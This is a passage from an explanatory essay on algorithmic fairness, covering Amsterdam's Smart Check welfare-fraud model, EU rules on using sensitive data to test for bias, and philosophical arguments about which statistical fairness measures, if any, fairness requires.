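A change in base rates can also make equal false positive shares unequal. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if only the base rates within each group change, error rates stay the same, so equalized odds is unaffected, but some other measures change. The false positive share is one of these, because its formula includes the base rate. For example, a group with a false positive rate of 20% and a base rate of 40% has a false positive share of 12%, as does a group with a false positive rate of 30% and a base rate of 60%. If the base rate falls to 7% in both groups,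 the same model's false positive shares become 19% and 28%.

This can't fully explain Amsterdam's result. Non-Dutch people had the higher base rate in the past data, so they should have been worse off in the pilot unless the two base rates had moved further apart. Instead, Dutch applicants were worse off. The error rates had probably changed too, as they did when X-ray models moved from Boston to other hospitals. Reweighting had balanced the records of people whom caseworkers had found suspicious, but the inputs may relate differently to nationality and to mistakes among ordinary applicants.

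The remaining possibility is that the difference arose by chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men, a 22% difference. If the model treated the sexes identically, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in three. To distinguish a 22% difference from chance with the usual confidence, the city would need around 400 wrongful flags. It would have to run the pilot about four times as long to collect them, and each one could lead to a needless investigation. Smaller groups, such as women with a non-Western nationality, would take even longer.

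The pilot proved neither that the corrected model was biased against women or Dutch nationals nor that it was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

### Advisers, recipients and caseworkers

Deloitte and the city's data protection advisers had approved the project, but the Participation Council, which advised the city on behalf of welfare recipients, opposed it. In March 2022, after three meetings with the developers, the council called for the project to end. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor, which the city then removed. Its larger objection was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. The model was also designed to detect honest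 mistakes, which are more common than fraud. That only partly answers the objection, because the city would still have profiled everyone to find a small minority. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that no adjustment could make the tool acceptable. Reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and nobody could check every combination. More fundamentally, he doubted that a government may judge people by how others with similar records behaved. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and its usefulness was unproven. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it.

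Some of this applies equally to caseworkers, who also judge strangers from experience and whose biases the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the project meant returning to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

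Berkers and Chen have a good answer to the complaint that the model was biased, but not to the complaint that it was disproportionate. Equal treatment does not determine how many people the city should investigate. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which treated honest applicants equally but subjected all of them to an unnecessary visit. Smart Check's best justification was that it would spare people investigations. Without clear evidence that it did, stopping was reasonable, though it left the caseworkers' bias in place.

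### What EU law allows

Amsterdam kept nationality and gender out of the model but needed both to test it, and nationality to correct it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some tests of this kind difficult because it restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that age and gender are not on the list. Nationality is not on it either, but it is an incomplete substitute for ethnicity. A Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco could count as Dutch in Amsterdam's figures, even though children of migrants were among the main victims of the childcare scandal.

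The GDPR also kept the city from giving journalists its records of individual applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters instead sent their code to the city, whose staff ran it on the real data and returned only totals. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Under an exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024, organisations that develop "high-risk" AI systems could use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to all AI systems, as part of a package of changes known as the digital omnibus. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked that such use still be allowed only where strictly necessary, according to National Law Review.

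The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, keeps that condition and took effect on 27 July. It deletes Article 10(5) and moves the exception to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) and systems that are not high-risk. Amsterdam would therefore qualify both as developer and as user. For these additional cases, the possible bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the following conditions.

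- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised staff have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
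- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Because other parties are banned from accessing the data, outside auditors may have to send in their tests to be run on it, as the reporters did.

Article 4a permits more testing than the law requires. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for systems in listed sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). For everyone else, the new article explicitly creates no duty to test. A second omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is not yet law, though the news page *Digitaler Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026.

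Permission to use ethnicity data also doesn't help a city that has never recorded it. American lenders without race data estimate race from names and addresses, but this method works poorly for gaps as small as those Amsterdam was trying to measure.

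## Which measures does fairness itself require?

Amsterdam chose to distribute wrongful investigations equally and rejected predictive parity. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered, but did not pass, a bill requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Such choices would be easier to defend if fairness required models to satisfy a particular measure. Philosophers have searched for such a measure, and the best-known result is an argument that almost none of the proposed measures is necessary for fairness.

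### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a single fair predictor that violates a measure is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that measure. People disagree about whether any real model is fair, so he invents a predictor that he expects everybody to accept as fair.

Each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to room A or room B, also at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads on a single toss. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No other method could be expected to do as well, and the predictions do not depend on which room a person is in.

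Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |
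| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Researchers have proposed equalising each of these ten quantities, but the rooms differ on all of them. Only an eleventh measure, calibration within groups, is satisfied. The rooms differ because most coins in room A are far from 50% and all those in room B are close to it, an effect called infra-marginality. The impossibility theorems that followed the COMPAS dispute do not apply here, because they require different base rates and the two rooms have the same one.

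Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten measures. The argument has three premises: the predictor is perfectly fair, it violates all ten measures, and a necessary condition must hold in every fair case. By "fair", Hedden means that the predictor isn't unfair to anyone because of the group they belong to. The second premise is a matter of arithmetic and the third is a matter of logic, so a critic has to dispute the first or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to.

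He accepts that unequal rates can still be evidence of unfairness, and that rooms differ from races, which shape people's lives and have been grounds for oppression. The rooms are also very small. Chance would almost never divide thousands of people as unevenly as it divides these 40, so when two large groups have very different mixes of risk, the difference probably has another cause, and an auditor has reason to look for it.

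The example doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration either. Hedden argues for calibration separately, on the grounds that if a score corresponds to different risks in different groups, relying on it seems to treat people differently because of their group. He also thinks fairness may require blindness, but shows that blindness can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. A predictor can then be calibrated in both rooms only if it uses the room. In such a case Hedden is inclined to give up blindness, which in Broward County would mean using sex in the scores.

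### Predictions based on other people

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that Hedden's coins differ morally from the people real models score. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but COMPAS has to rely on what other defendants did because nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times.

Viganò and colleagues compare two car insurers. One bases a driver's premium only on that driver's record, while the other also considers the accidents of people of similar age and gender. The second makes careful drivers pay for strangers' accidents. Viganò and colleagues trace this objection to a duty to treat people as individuals, which stronger reasons can override. For example, a doctor in an emergency should use group statistics if they improve a patient's chance of survival.

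On this view, a prediction based on other people needs a justification, and that justification may have conditions. Suppose such a prediction raises the chance of preventing a grave wrong from 60% to 80%. Viganò and colleagues suggest that this benefit might make the prediction fair only if its mistakes harm different groups proportionately, and that "proportionately" might mean equalized odds. The coin predictor needs no such justification, so its fairness doesn't rule out this condition for COMPAS.

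That is logically correct, but it shows only that fairness might require equalized odds, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which measure, if any, fairness requires. Hedden's second example is harder for them to answer. In it, the people scored by any calibrated model of reoffending or loan default are sent to two rooms at random. The ten measures can fail again, although this model may well have learned from other people's records. The people scored could complain about being judged by strangers' behaviour, but that complaint would have nothing to do with their room. Making the same number of mistakes about people in the other room wouldn't treat anyone more as an individual either.

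The two insurers also differ less than they seem to. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that even evidence about one person depends on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that an insurer can generalise from a driver's own past. But a ten-year record with two accidents is too short to show how much those accidents should raise the premium, so an insurer would normally work that out from other drivers' records.

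### Three ways to keep equal error rates

Hedden's argument is compatible with the view that unequal errors are a warning sign. He attributes one version of this view to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate as possible evidence of unfairness. The ratio may indicate which mistake a decision-maker is more willing to make. On ProPublica's counts, it was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if the county preferred to err towards detaining Black defendants and releasing white ones.

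The coin example doesn't refute this view, because evidence can sometimes mislead. But the ratio misleads easily. Among the loan applicants described earlier, it was 6 in group *a* and about 0.3 in group *b*, although the bank used the same accurate scores and the same cut-off for everyone. An auditor who finds unequal ratios should check the cut-offs and the spread of risks before concluding that anyone applied a double standard.

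The philosopher David Gray Grant makes the stronger claim that procedural fairness requires equalized odds, but he changes what counts as an error. In the usual version, whether a decision was wrong depends on the later outcome, while in Grant's it depends on whether the person qualified for the decision when it was made. A person in room B with a 60% coin was more likely than not to get heads, so predicting heads was right even if the coin landed tails. By this standard, the predictor makes no errors in either room, so it satisfies the revised measure.

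This version also avoids the problem of infra-marginality. A bank that refuses someone whose true risk of default is 60% has made no error, even if that person would have repaid. The measure can still detect a real wrong, such as detaining low-risk women because a gender-blind score overstates their risk.

Grant's version is a more plausible account of what fairness requires than the original, but it is a much less practical test. Court records show who was rearrested but not what each person's risk was, so nobody can count the errors directly. An auditor would need a better estimate of risk than the score being audited, and Grant accepts that people can't always tell whether a procedure is fair in his sense. His version can also conflict with calibration when base rates differ, as the original can.

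In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) still uses outcomes to measure fairness but changes which people an auditor compares. He uses matching, which means constructing datasets in which the groups have similar characteristics (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*). He argues that equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict once both measures include matching.

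An auditor might, for example, match the loan applicants by score, keeping 25 high scorers and 25 low scorers from each group. In each matched group, 20 of the 50 people would default. Both groups would then have the same false positive rate (10 of 30, or 33%), false negative rate (5 of 20, or 25%) and positive predictive value (60%).

But the result depends on which characteristics the auditor matches. The lender that refused everyone in the eastern district passes if the auditor matches applicants by district, because Black and white applicants from the same district fare identically. It fails if the auditor matches them by income and credit history instead, because it refused far more of the Black applicants than of the white applicants with similar finances. Matched groups may also still have different base rates, as men and women with the same criminal record do, and the measures then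 conflict again. Choosing what to match therefore requires deciding which differences between groups are legitimate, and statistics can't settle that.

Another approach is to weaken calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a less demanding condition, Spanning, that can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. But showing that two measures are compatible doesn't show that fairness requires either.

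### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Defenders of calibration usually say that it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and compares acting on miscalibrated scores to using the wrong cut-offs. The race-blind diabetes score had the same effect as using the wrong cut-offs.

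In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration can't guarantee that scores mean the same thing, because everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, a model gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows how likely people in each group are to have the outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
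| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. It isn't calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. A judge would estimate her risk at 80% if he considered only her race or her age, 67.5% if he considered only her sex, and 70% if he considered all three. He can't work out which figure to use from the fact that the score is calibrated by race, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

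Checking more groups helps but can't completely solve the problem. Any imperfect model would be miscalibrated for a group made up only of people it was wrong about. Hu adds that if the judge had a reliable way to find the right group for each defendant, he could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need the assurance calibration is supposed to give.

Hu argues that even if a score of 8 means the same for Black people as a group as it does for white people as a group, that is little comfort to Emily, who isn't the average member of any group. Hedden makes the narrower claim that calibration guards against unfairness to people because of their group. Hu answers that a model using many traits doesn't score Emily "as a woman" or "as a white person", and that no statistic can show which group membership explains a mistake about her. Hu thinks simplified examples hide this problem because the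 people in them have only one trait, such as the room they are in.

Hu is right that calibration by race doesn't ensure that two people with the same score have the same risk. But a failure of calibration is informative even if nobody knows which group is the correct one for each person. If men who score 8 have a risk of 92.5% and women who score 8 have a risk of 67.5%, a judge who knows a defendant's sex can predict risk more accurately than with the score alone. Calibration is therefore a useful test of whether a score has left out available information. Hu allows that calibration may have some justification other than that equal scores mean the same thing.

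Some philosophers doubt that miscalibration is always unfair. Hu discusses an example from Benjamin Eva in which a model uses drivers' credit scores to predict their risk of an accident. Old drivers with good credit have a 2.5% risk, and those with bad credit have a 5% risk. Young drivers have a 3.75% risk whatever their credit. The model predicts a 5% risk for everyone with good credit and a 10% risk for everyone with bad credit. It therefore overstates risk more for old drivers among people with good credit, and more for young drivers among people with bad credit. These differences balance, so Eva considers the model fair to both age groups.

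Hu doubts this, because the model sorts young drivers by something unrelated to their risk. Her objection is convincing, since a young driver with bad credit is penalized for a pattern found only among old drivers, and it doesn't help him that young drivers with good credit do relatively well. The race-blind model of colorectal cancer had a similar defect in its use of family history.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. That may be partly because employers rarely keep the records that would reveal miscalibration. If an employer learned that women it rated "good" consistently outperformed men with the same rating, the women would have a reasonable complaint.

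### Judging policies by their consequences

Corbett-Davies and colleagues propose comparing what different policies do to people, instead of looking for a formula that every fair policy must satisfy. Their main illustration is a simulated college with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Applicants from one racial group have had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers both their preparation and their test scores. The college uses only race and test score to estimate each applicant's chance of graduating if admitted.

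The admissions committee wants a well-prepared class, measured by the sum of those chances, and to admit many students from the disadvantaged group. Its members all prefer more of both, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues then impose five causal fairness constraints, one at a time.

- Counterfactual fairness: race may not affect admission at all, even indirectly.
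- Path-specific fairness: race may not affect admission through particular causal routes, such as the effect of schooling on test scores apart from its effect on preparation.
- Counterfactual equalized odds: the college admits the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- Principal fairness: the college admits the same share of each race among applicants whose prospects are alike both if it admits them and if it rejects them.
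- Counterfactual predictive parity: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same for each race.

Under all five measures, the college admitted a class that was less diverse and less prepared than another it could have admitted. Counterfactual fairness again allowed only a lottery that gave every applicant an equal chance, as did path-specific fairness.

These results arise partly because an efficient policy sets one cut-off per race. If the college has admitted one applicant and rejected another of the same race with a better chance of graduating, swapping them improves preparation without changing diversity. With two races and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. Because the college can freely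 choose only one cut-off, it can satisfy both conditions only by coincidence.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) has an available alternative that every committee member would prefer. This holds if members agree on which of two applicants of the same race is the better choice, even if they disagree on how much diversity is worth.

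The theorem doesn't cover demographic parity, equal false positive rates or counterfactual predictive parity. With two groups, each of these sets a single condition, which a suitable pair of cut-offs may satisfy. For instance, the college could achieve demographic parity by admitting the strongest quarter of each race. If the weakest student admitted from the disadvantaged group is less well prepared than the weakest admitted from the other group, no policy can improve on this one in both respects. Counterfactual predictive parity did badly in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't imply that it always will.

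The better alternatives face a legal obstacle because they generally need a different cut-off for each race. In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, although they may consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. An American college may therefore be unable to adopt the policies that make the constraints look wasteful by comparison.

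The simulation also counts only two goals. Someone who believes that race should never influence admission, even indirectly, would say it leaves out the most important goal. That position is coherent, but holding it means accepting a class with fewer disadvantaged students and weaker preparation than the college could have had.

### Institutions instead of algorithms

Even a thorough comparison of admission rules holds the rest of the college fixed. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness in the sense that matters is a property of whole decision-making systems, including the officials, the appeals process and the society around them. He considers it effectively a category error to call an algorithm fair or unfair based on its statistics.

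He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed might still be unjust, and defendants might have no good way to challenge their scores. In hiring, employers use automated personality tests mainly for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely for the engineers who build the tests. A fairness measure applied to one hiring system at a time can't detect that pattern.

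His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after the state introduced risk assessment for bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the tool was no more biased than the judges, but that judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within the same county, releases of Black and white defendants rose by similar amounts. Tests of the scores alone could not have revealed this difference between counties.

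Hedden reaches a related conclusion, though he thinks an algorithm can be fair in itself. He compares an accurate predictor with a congestion charge, which falls hardest on poorer drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Likewise, the best answer to a predictor's unequal effects may be to change sentencing or welfare rather than the predictor.

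As Hedden acknowledges, a company that sells risk scores can't change the tax system or the courts. The main gap in Narayanan's position is similar, because people who build or audit a model often control only the model and still need to know what to check. He answers that fairness measures are at best diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and that models should never be required to satisfy them. He and Hedden agree more on this point than the phrase "category error" suggests.

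### Whose values count

Judging a policy by its consequences requires weighing them against each other, and people disagree about how to do that. In the Broward example, Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed how many detentions would be justified to prevent one violent crime. Narayanan cites a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If that is right, a court should release nearly everyone it now detains as a risk, and it hardly matters whether the court uses one cut-off or two.

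Officials may not know their own values in advance. Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators learn how much they care about, say, speed or accuracy by choosing between specific policies. But a learning algorithm must be given its goal at the start. If officials can't supply one, the engineers may do so, perhaps based on what is easiest to compute. Narayanan believes something similar has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have prioritised total benefit over other principles without much public debate. He wants voters, not scholars or engineers, to settle such conflicts.

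People who disagree about values can still agree on some comparisons. The committee in the admissions example could reject a policy that was worse than another on both counts without agreeing on the value of diversity. It would need that agreement to choose among the remaining policies.

People may also want mistakes to be spread equally for its own sake, or because of a particular history. After the childcare scandal, for instance, Amsterdam could reasonably decide that a needless investigation does more damage when the person is a migrant, and accept some loss of accuracy to prevent such investigations. Equal error rates would then be one goal among several, and the city could decide how many extra investigations of other people it would accept to achieve them.
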